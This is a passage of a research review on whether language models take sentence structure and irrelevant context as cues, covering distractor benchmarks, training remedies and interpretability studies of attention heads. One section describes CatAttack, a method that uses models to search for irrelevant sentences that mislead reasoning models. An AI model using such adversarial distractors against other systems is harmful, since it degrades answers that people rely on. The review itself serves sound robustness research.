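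Some of the scores may also come from very few cases. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one-eighth, and its four cross-domain scores are all multiples of one-ninth, as they would be if the groups had only eight and nine cases. The fall from 100 to 44 percent would then be from eight out of eight to four out of nine, which is suggestive but could change a lot with a larger sample.

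The study did not include reasoning models, though Zewe reported that the team hoped to examine them later. A reasoning model might restate a question before answering it, which could weaken the influence of the original grammar. Or it might make the same mistaken association at the start of its chain of thought and then build on it. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini don't show which is more likely.

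### Evidence from other studies

If models generally took structure for meaning, changing the structure of a question should often change their answer. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested this on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made two new versions of each question in three standard tests, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that changed the grammar but kept the words as far as possible, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

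On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changing the grammar lowered it by 1.64. The difference was smaller on the other tests. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, scores fell by an average of 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with changed grammar. On a set of clinical cases marked out of 50, the average drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar.

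The figure for synonyms probably overstates how much models depend on exact words. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the change removes information as well as familiar wording, and might make a well-read person hesitate too. This could also help explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, since they knew more of the standard terms that the synonyms replaced.

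Grammar had only a small effect, and the models could usually cope when a familiar question appeared in a different structure. This suggests that changes in sentence structure rarely cause serious misunderstanding in ordinary multiple-choice questions. It doesn't rule out the shortcut that Shaib and colleagues describe, because putting a question in the passive doesn't give it the form typical of another topic.

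*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models often failed maths questions with an unfamiliar structure, even when the underlying task was the same. Restructuring the sentences helped, including for models that performed well overall. The paper argues that a question's structure prompts the model to use a particular method, which may be the wrong one. This is similar to the idea that models link grammar to topic. But unfamiliar sentences can also be harder to read, and a model could misread a question and get it wrong without having learned such a link.

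Another approach is to test how abstract a model's knowledge of grammar is. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, such as ones in which white things always blorked red things. Wilson and Frank then tested whether they would put the right nouns in the right places in passive sentences, in which red things were blorked by white things.

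People did about as well on the passive sentences as on the active ones, even though "blorked" had no obvious meaning. The models, which included the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, did worse on the passive ones. They also struggled when buildings blorked vehicles, where "blorked" resembles uncommon verbs such as "shelter". They succeeded only when people blorked drinks, where they could treat "blorked" like a common verb such as "drink" or "sip". Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' knowledge of grammar depends on particular words and meanings in a way that people's does not.

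This fits the poor results on nonsense prompts. If a model's representation of a grammatical template depends mainly on the words that usually fill it, the model may not recognize the template when it is filled with absurd words. But the models in this study were small, with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent grammar more abstractly.

At least one much larger model, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), appears to represent templates separately from words. Acevedo and colleagues averaged its internal activity over sentences that shared a template but differed in meaning, so the average should mostly reflect the template. When they subtracted this average from the activity for individual sentences, the activity for sentences with the same template became much less similar. They did the same for meaning, using translations of each sentence into six languages.

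Removing the component for meaning had little effect on the information about grammar. Removing the component for grammar had a larger effect on the information about meaning, so the separation was only partial. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has the kind of information a grammatical shortcut would need, but the study did not test whether the model uses this information to choose answers. A model also needs to represent grammar to understand sentences properly.

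These studies and the results for nonsense prompts support a narrower claim than the one in the news coverage. Models can learn to associate a type of sentence with a topic, which can lead them to a wrong answer. But the type usually includes some of the words as well as the grammar, and for most of the models tested so far, changing the words hurts performance more than changing the grammar.

### Would more varied grammar help?

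Shaib and colleagues recommend that developers test for links between syntax and domain and vary the syntax more within each domain of their training data. A model that has seen questions about countries in many forms should be less likely to associate them with any one form. The researchers did not test this remedy, and its success may depend on how developers introduce the variety.

Suppose developers write country questions in ten templates and use those templates for no other topic. A model could still identify the topic from the grammar, although it would have to learn ten associations instead of one. The link between grammar and topic weakens only when the same templates also appear with other topics. Developers would therefore need to write each topic in several templates and reuse those templates across topics.

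*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for breaking such links. The researchers trained small models on facts about invented people, then taught them to answer questions about those people but to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers. In the questions about strangers, they varied how often a particular question template appeared with a particular attribute, such as profession. As this link became stronger, the models answered fewer questions about the invented people correctly and became less likely to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers.

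This resembles a test of the remedy in reverse, since less variety led to worse answers. But the templates differed in style and wording as well as grammar, so the experiment cannot show that varying syntax alone would be enough. The models were also far smaller than the ones people use.

Removing one shortcut can leave others in place. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of whether models can judge cause and effect, pairs its questions so that a model relying on similarity in meaning should get the wrong answer. Its developers found that models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so they wrote the same types of question in two forms, as a direct question and as a statement for the model to judge. Developers could vary training data in the same way, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

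*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an alternative method that finds and removes unwanted associations without naming them beforehand. It reports that the method outperformed earlier ones on realistic fine-tuning tasks while preserving the underlying features the model needs. This would be useful for grammar, because a model needs grammar to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words. A successful remedy would have to weaken the link between grammar and topic while leaving the model able to use grammar to work out who did what.

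## How much does irrelevant text lower accuracy?

Adding irrelevant text to a question, unlike rewording it, gives a model new content that it has to recognise as useless. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy dropped sharply, even with the best prompting techniques of the time.

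Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, and so did sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. This suggests that the models could often solve a problem despite the extra text, but did not do so reliably.

### Extra facts in school arithmetic

In the best-known later test, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

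Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The team took this variation as a sign of pattern matching, because every version of a problem needs the same reasoning.

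Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov published a statistical critique in 2025. A calculation shows why the variation in scores is weak evidence. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right. Its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap would be smaller if the model always got certain questions right, but differences of 12 to 15 points are still unsurprising for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

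The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss, since 21 of the 25 models scored higher on them than on a typical new version. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop even without a leak. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing new numbers from similar ranges.

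Irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. The team called this part of the test GSM-NoOp, because the added clauses call for no operation. One of the altered problems goes roughly like this:

> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

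Accuracy fell for every model. It dropped by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and also fell significantly for o1-preview, one of the strongest at the time. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) repeats the larger figure as a drop of "up to 65%" across all state-of-the-art models, but it comes from Phi-3-mini alone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models subtract the small kiwis because the training data contained similar problems that required subtraction. They also saw models treat the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. If they are right, the models are relying on shortcuts. A more charitable explanation is that school problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a model may interpret the remark about the small kiwis as an instruction to leave them out. The team did not give the problems to people,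 so it is unclear how many schoolchildren would also subtract them.

Worked examples did little to help most models. When the researchers put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, most models still failed, although a few that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better. When the prompt instead had eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause, with solutions that left it out, Llama-3-8B's accuracy didn't change and Phi-3's fell slightly.

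Worked examples that contain irrelevant details may themselves distract a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to correct worked examples, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about counting marbles. Altered examples that were still correct could lower accuracy on the next question in maths, logic and sentiment tasks, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

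The GSM-NoOp results cover models from 2024 and earlier. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, lost only about 3 percent on GSMIR, another set of maths problems with irrelevant information. That is a much smaller drop than Phi-3-mini's on GSM-NoOp, but the distractors are different, so it doesn't establish that newer models would get the kiwi problem right.

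### A sentence about cats

The extra clause in the kiwi problem is about kiwis, but in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any maths problem. According to The Decoder, their method, CatAttack, used GPT-4o to propose sentences, the cheaper model DeepSeek V3 to try solving problems with those sentences attached, and a third model to judge the answers. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1.

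Adding the irrelevant "interesting fact" that cats sleep most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The overall effect of such sentences is less clear, because *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* expresses it in two ways. The abstract gives an increase of more than 300 percent, which would mean at least four times as many errors. The main text describes models as more than "300% likely" to be wrong, which sounds like three times as many. The Decoder also reported a tripling.

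Both figures are multiples of the original error rate, and a multiple can be large even when few answers change. A model whose error rate rises from 2% to 4% makes twice as many mistakes but loses only two percentage points of accuracy. The attack also kept the sentences that worked best, so the results show a model's weak spots and probably overstate how much an ordinary irrelevant remark lowers accuracy.

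### Pages of Shakespeare

Assistants and software agents often work with long prompts full of old documents and earlier attempts. To study this, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a problem, under a label that described them as old data. They tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
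|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

All five models wrote less before answering, and gpt-oss-120b wrote only half as much. It did even worse on a set of graduate-level science questions, falling from 78.3 to 57.6 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6. Gemini answered ten fewer of the 400 olympiad problems correctly, which could be chance.

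The models did not seem to treat the plays as part of the problem. Shakespeare came up only briefly, if at all, in the chains of thought that Rodionov and colleagues read. When they replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas (minor results used in proofs) from olympiad problems, accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 68.0 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

Nobody had chosen the lemmas to help with these problems, so many of them were probably useless too, and being on the right subject made no difference. This suggests that the length of the prompt, or the unusual setting, did more harm than the irrelevance of the plays. Longer passages also have a larger effect. On an easier set of maths problems, a few hundred tokens of Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent, and much longer passages shortened it by half.

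Most of the lost reasoning would have checked answers the model had already reached. On the easier problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12 percent less before its first candidate answer and 36 percent less after it. Rodionov and colleagues therefore took finished chains of thought from the Shakespeare condition and added an instruction to wait and check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8 percent with them removed. Less checking explains part of the lost accuracy, but the extra text also made the checks less effective.

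Asking for maximum effort from the start raised Gemma's accuracy to 70.9 percent and Qwen3.5-27B's to 70.5 percent, but gpt-oss-120b's fell further, to 61.8 percent.

A second task in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when irrelevant text has little effect. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped from 82.8 to 67.0 percent when the prompt contained two separate olympiad problems to solve, a much larger loss than text from Shakespeare caused. In a smaller experiment with Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, the Shakespeare text lowered accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems, so a test with only easy questions could miss the effect.

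### Extra rules in a logic puzzle

In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested distractors that look like part of the problem. They generated logic puzzles from rules such as "if a food item is perishable and served hot, it is not sour". The model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Distractor rules share a property with the real ones but never affect the answer. For example, a rule that all perishable food comes in jars would be irrelevant if nothing else in the puzzle mentioned jars.

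These are the percentages of correct answers, from 576 puzzles in each column:

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
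| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.4 |

Irrelevant text barely changed the accuracy of the two strongest models. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than 21 points without reasoning and less than 3 with it, but Qwen3-32B lost 26 points even with reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether distractors lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy through their content or only by making the prompts longer. They took the puzzles without distractors and added 600 tokens of filler, about as much text as 20 distractor rules. Accuracy was 75.7 percent, almost the same as without the filler. So for this model, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the distractors' content rather than their length. This doesn't contradict the Shakespeare result, because the plays were about a hundred times longer and the olympiad problems needed far more checking.

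The puzzle results also show how much the choice of measure matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro made two mistakes without distractors and seven with 20 of them. Its accuracy fell by less than a point, but in the relative terms that CatAttack uses, its error rate more than tripled.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) used simpler puzzles and up to 128 distractor rules. Each puzzle has a four-step chain, in which one made-up name implies the next, and the distractors use entirely different names. Several fairly small open models, including gpt-oss:20b and qwen3.5-9b, got every puzzle right even with 128 distractors. Three other small models scored 80 percent with 128 distractors, and deepseek-r1:14b scored 65 percent with 64.

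These scores are less reliable than the QMFOL ones. Each comes from at most 20 puzzles, so a single mistake lowers the score by at least five points. The distractors are also easier to ignore, because a solver can follow the chain by looking for the next matching name. More importantly, the right answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. Some of the models may have favored "True", since those without reasoning training usually gave that answer even in another part of the test, where the rules contradicted each other. QMFOL avoids this problem because its three answers are equally common.

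### Distractors that become part of the argument

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 ignore useless rules, but it seems to have the opposite effect in some models that answer questions about pictures. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) edited 506 pictures from existing tests, adding something true and noticeable but irrelevant to the question. People then checked each picture to make sure the right answer had not changed.

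Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points of accuracy on pictures edited to include distractors, while its reasoning version lost 4.0. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. When the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the pictures, the reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the models they were built on. The reasoning models' extra losses therefore seem specific to distractors.

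The distractor appeared much more often in models' wrong answers than in their right ones. For GPT-5, it appeared in 53 percent of wrong answers and 9 percent of right ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models often treat the distractor as evidence and use it to reach a wrong answer.

That probably explains some of the failures, but GPT-5 may have failed many of these questions even without the distractor, and mentioned it because it already couldn't work out the answer. About 57 of its wrong answers mentioned the distractor, yet it got only about 18 fewer questions right than it did with the original pictures.

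The results for pictures and logic puzzles may differ because the studies tested different kinds of models. Zheng and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in large general-purpose systems, whereas most of the reasoning models Sun and colleagues tested were small ones that various teams had retrained. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points on the edited pictures, about half as many as the older GPT-4o lost.

### Which distractors still work?

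The effect of irrelevant text depends on both the kind of text and the model:

| Kind of distractor | Clear loss of accuracy | Little or no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short unrelated text | DeepSeek R1, with sentences chosen to mislead | Qwen3-32B, with plain filler |
| Very long text | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Plausible extra numbers | Models up to 2024, including o1-preview | No clear case |
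| Extra rules that share terms with the real ones | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
| Extra rules with nothing in common | deepseek-r1:14b and some smaller models | gpt-oss:20b, qwen3.5-9b |
| Irrelevant details in pictures | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and its reasoning versions | Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning |

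Stray context therefore seems to affect language models in more than one way. The error on the kiwi problem looks like the result of a shortcut, and some of the errors with extra rules might be too. In the Shakespeare result, however, the models recognised the text as irrelevant and then did less work on the problem.

A general procedure would explain the stability of the strongest models, but so would training that included plenty of irrelevant sentences, since on Chang's account a learner needs to have seen that such sentences change nothing. Outsiders can't check the training data of Gemini or GPT-5.4, but they can train smaller models on irrelevant sentences and test whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar kinds of distractor.

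### Training models to ignore distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated maths problems in which they could control the number and position of distractors in the underlying chain of steps. The distractors led models to choose wrong steps and to make arithmetic mistakes. Training with strong distractors improved accuracy on problems both within and outside the range of the training data. All the problems came from the same generator, so this is a fairly mild test of whether the skill transfers.

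Rodionov and colleagues tried something similar with long prompts. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples that often began with up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation, then tested it with 32,000 tokens. After this training, the model's reasoning was almost as long with Shakespeare as without it. Its accuracy with Shakespeare rose from 91.4 to 93.8 percent, below the 96.1 percent it reached on the problems alone. With unrelated conversation, accuracy barely improved, from 89.1 to 89.8 percent. The additional reasoning was less useful than it would have been in a prompt without irrelevant text.

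*Seirênes* uses distractors that change as the model improves. The same model writes misleading hints for maths problems and tries to solve the problems despite them. The reward for a hint is the model's success rate without it minus its success rate with it. If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is small if the problem was already too hard or if the hint doesn't mislead the model, so the model learns to write hints for problems that it can solve but might still get wrong.

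This training made Qwen3-4B-Instruct better at ordinary maths. Its average over seven tests rose from 47.8 to 58.0 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard method with the same training budget. The researchers also tried it on distractors that it had not met in training, and measured how much accuracy it lost to them:

| Test with added distractors | Loss before training | Loss after training |
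|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| GSMIR (maths) | 2.96 | 3.05 |

The benefit partly carried over to other tests. The accuracy loss fell by almost half on general knowledge, even though the training problems were all mathematical, but only a little on science questions. It did not improve on GSMIR, perhaps because it was already small. Three other training methods, which gave the model helpful hints, did not reduce the average loss at all, so extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the comparison leaves out the standard method with the same training budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the misleading hints.

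Hints written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. The hints were typically half-true steps towards a solution, which are harder to dismiss than an irrelevant fact about cats.

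## What does irrelevant text change inside a model?

Test scores show how often irrelevant text leads a model to a wrong answer, but not whether the model has lost the knowledge it needs or still has it and fails to use it. To find out, researchers record the internal activity of small open models, change one part of it, and see how this affects the answer.

### How a fact becomes an answer

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to those numbers, and the running total for a token is its *residual stream*. Some additions come from *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The other additions come from *feed-forward blocks*, which work on one token at a time and can add associations from the training data.

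After the last layer, the network uses the residual stream of the prompt's last token to give every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The scores determine the probability that each token comes next:

P(token) = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

A word can therefore become less likely because its own logit falls or because other logits rise.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward blocks add many associations to the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt. Later layers use that information to extract "Apple" from the associations. Attention heads performed this extraction in about 70 percent of the predictions.

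### The capital of Germany

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated where irrelevant text interferes with this process. In their main example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". The researchers put different texts before it and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin":

| Kind of context | Text before the question | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
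| Helpful | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other logits stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 in the logit for "Berlin" would cut its odds against any other word to a tenth of their previous value. The longer sentence about computers lowers the logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich does, although it doesn't suggest another capital.

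The effects are smaller when averaged over many facts. Across five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL), helpful text raised the right answer's logit by 0.5 to 1.0, and long irrelevant passages lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9. Short unrelated facts lowered it in four of the models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The right answer's logit is also an imperfect measure of harm, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Llama, short unrelated facts lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. With long passages, the logit fell by 1.88 and the lead shrank by 1.20.

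The fall in the logit levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text. The effect of the Shakespeare passages kept growing well beyond that length, so the fall in the logit was probably not its only cause.

### Where "Berlin" loses support

Feed-forward blocks add words associated with Germany to the "Germany" token. Kukreja and colleagues found that this signal was effectively unchanged when irrelevant text came first, so the model doesn't seem to lose its information about Germany. But the blocks also add associated words to irrelevant tokens, such as words associated with computers to the "Computers" token.

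Some attention heads, which the researchers call parroting heads, then copy irrelevant words to the last token, where the model forms its answer. To check that these heads copy the word itself, the researchers replaced the information at one token with another word's information and kept the heads' attention fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word. Copying was much stronger when the prompt repeated the word that had come just before the copied one, but 7 to 26 percent of the copying remained without that cue.

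Other heads, in the middle layers, pick up answers from the context and attend little to irrelevant text. They gave 19 to 27 percent of their attention to the right answer in a helpful sentence and only about 1 percent to unrelated filler, but the model's support for the right answer still fell.

To find the heads involved in this loss, the researchers gave each one a score:

score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's contribution to the right answer)

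A rise in the contribution counts as zero. The highest-scoring heads are the *intrusion heads*. Most are in later layers, including 17 of the top 20 in Llama.

When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it and add words from it to the last token. The logit of the right answer, "Berlin", falls because the heads now contribute less from the question itself. The part of their output that comes from the irrelevant text has almost no direct effect on that logit.

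The researchers chose intrusion heads because they contribute less to the right answer, so a better test of the heads' importance used new questions. In this test, the researchers replaced the top 20 heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. For short unrelated facts, this recovered 24 percent of the lost logit in Llama, 18 percent in Mistral, 58 percent in Pythia and 93 percent in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with 20 random heads recovered 2 to 5 percent. The intrusion heads clearly matter, but most of the loss in Llama and Mistral must have other causes.

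It is also unclear how much the content of the irrelevant text matters. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, irrelevant text still promoted its own words, but much of the difference in the heads' support for the right answer disappeared. A clear drop in that support remained only for long passages in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. Having any text before the question may cause part of the effect.

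The name "intrusion head" may also suggest a more definite role than these experiments can establish. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that a Qwen model needed for arithmetic with clock times. Their activity contained readable information about the task, and restoring it repaired most of the damage from switching them off. These findings alone don't establish that the heads determine which operation the model performs. When Quirke moved their activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, the effect was no larger than in a control where both problems needed the same operation.

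### Repairing the answer

Kukreja and colleagues tried several repairs. Some use a clean run, in which the model processes the same question without the irrelevant text. Those repairs are useful only for diagnosis, because anyone who could do a clean run could use its answer instead.

| Change to the network | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give all middle-layer attention heads their clean outputs at the last token | 41 to 90% of the lost logit in four models, no clear recovery in Qwen | Needs a clean run and removes 33 to 87% of the benefit of helpful text |
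| Give the last token its clean residual stream, late in the network | 97.6% of the lost accuracy | Needs a clean run at every step of the answer |
| Stop about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context | 57% of the lost accuracy | Someone has to mark the context, and some helpful information may be lost |

The accuracy figures are averages over four tests of maths, general knowledge and medical questions with added distractors. In one of them, HotpotQA, each question needs facts from two Wikipedia passages. Llama answered 68 percent correctly with only those passages and 18 percent when the researchers added eight irrelevant paragraphs. Blocking the ten heads raised the 18 percent to 47 percent, and swapping in the clean residual stream raised it to 62 percent.

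The 97.6 percent figure is weak evidence of where the damage began. In Llama, the researchers made the swap at layer 30 of 32, when the network had almost finished computing its next token, so the swap supplies most of the clean run's answer.

Blocking the heads removes what they would have added from the context and strengthens what they add from the rest of the prompt. A head's attention always totals 100 percent, so if a quarter of it had gone to the context, its attention to the rest of the prompt grows by a third. The researchers excluded heads that are important for using helpful text from the blocking. When they instead blocked the top 20 intrusion heads, which included some of those, recovery fell to about 30 percent.

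Blocking had uneven results. On the medical questions, it recovered none of the loss for Mistral or Qwen with two irrelevant abstracts, but 75 and 87 percent, respectively, with four. It barely changed Llama's logits on simple facts such as capitals, although the team had used such facts to find the heads. The gains on longer tasks may therefore come partly from some other effect. When a prompt contained both helpful and irrelevant text, blocking a larger set of 20 intrusion heads from all of that text made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

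All five models in the circuit analysis were base models, without instruction tuning, and the largest had about 8 billion parameters. The clean swap also worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that those models contain similar intrusion heads. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, 13 of the top 20 intrusion heads were the same as in the base version. It is not known whether the same mechanism explains the much smaller accuracy losses of the strongest current models.

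### Contextual entrainment

The words that intrusion heads add from irrelevant text are one example of a more general effect. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any word in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely to appear in the answer. They call this *contextual entrainment*. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about which continent Greece is in makes "Promotion" a more likely answer.

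The probability of such a word can rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually starts between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the word often remains unlikely. In a test on capital cities, mentioning another country's capital moved that city from about 1,757th to 38th on average in Llama's ranking of possible next tokens, while the right answer stayed first.

Niu and colleagues found 36 heads in Llama that produced most of this effect for capitals. Switching off these entrainment heads dropped the wrong city back to about 1,290th place and barely changed performance on other tasks. They found different sets of heads for other relations, such as currencies, and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) revised this conclusion. The paper used a mixture of 19 relations to find a single set of 80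 heads, and switching these off worked about as well as switching off a separate set for each relation. Of the 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets.

Promoting irrelevant words and weakening the right answer seem to be at least partly separate processes. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads are among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. That is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. But the two groups also occupy different parts of the network, with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads in the last third.

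Larger models aren't consistently less prone to entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested older models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost a false statement gave to a wrong answer fell from 9.7 to 2.3 logits, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how likely models with up to 72 billion parameters were to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt. Larger models were generally less likely to do so, but slightly more likely when the sentence was false.

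Instruction tuning seems to help more. In Liu and Chu's tests, an unrelated true statement lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79 to 45 percent, but the tuned version only fell from 79 to 73 percent. The results for intrusion heads in base models may therefore overstate the problem in chatbots.

### What this means for pattern matching

In the Germany example, the model still has the knowledge, but it influences the answer less. A mistake after irrelevant text therefore doesn't show that the model never learned the fact. It also doesn't show whether the model would have recalled the answer or calculated it without the irrelevant text.

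Entrainment looks like a learned pattern. Documents tend to reuse their own words, so next-token training should reward a model for assigning higher probability to words that have already appeared. This fits Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval, in which extra text does harm by making other continuations more likely. Entrainment is harder to explain as the kind of shortcut Shaib and colleagues describe, because "computers" is not a cue for any particular capital.

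Irrelevant text can also cause mistakes other than copying. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models for the original language of a work called *A Secret*. Llama-3 normally answered "French", but after a sentence about the Honda Civic it answered "Japanese", a word that was not in the prompt. The model seems to have combined the kind of answer the question needed, a language, with Honda's country.

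Of 500 likely answers that appeared only after the researchers added irrelevant text, 71 percent combined the right kind of answer with something from that text. Inside the models, signals for the general category, such as "languages", appeared in earlier layers than signals for a specific answer. Signals for an answer based on the question then competed with signals for one based on the irrelevant text. Among 1,000 answers based on the irrelevant text, 465 switched back to ones based on the question when the model could attend only to the question in two layers. The same kind of mistake was about as common in a model with 70 billion parameters.

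Cheng and colleagues conclude that models can generalise using abstract categories, but unreliably. This counts against the idea that models only repeat stored text. It is compatible with recombination, as long as "Japanese" was within coverage.

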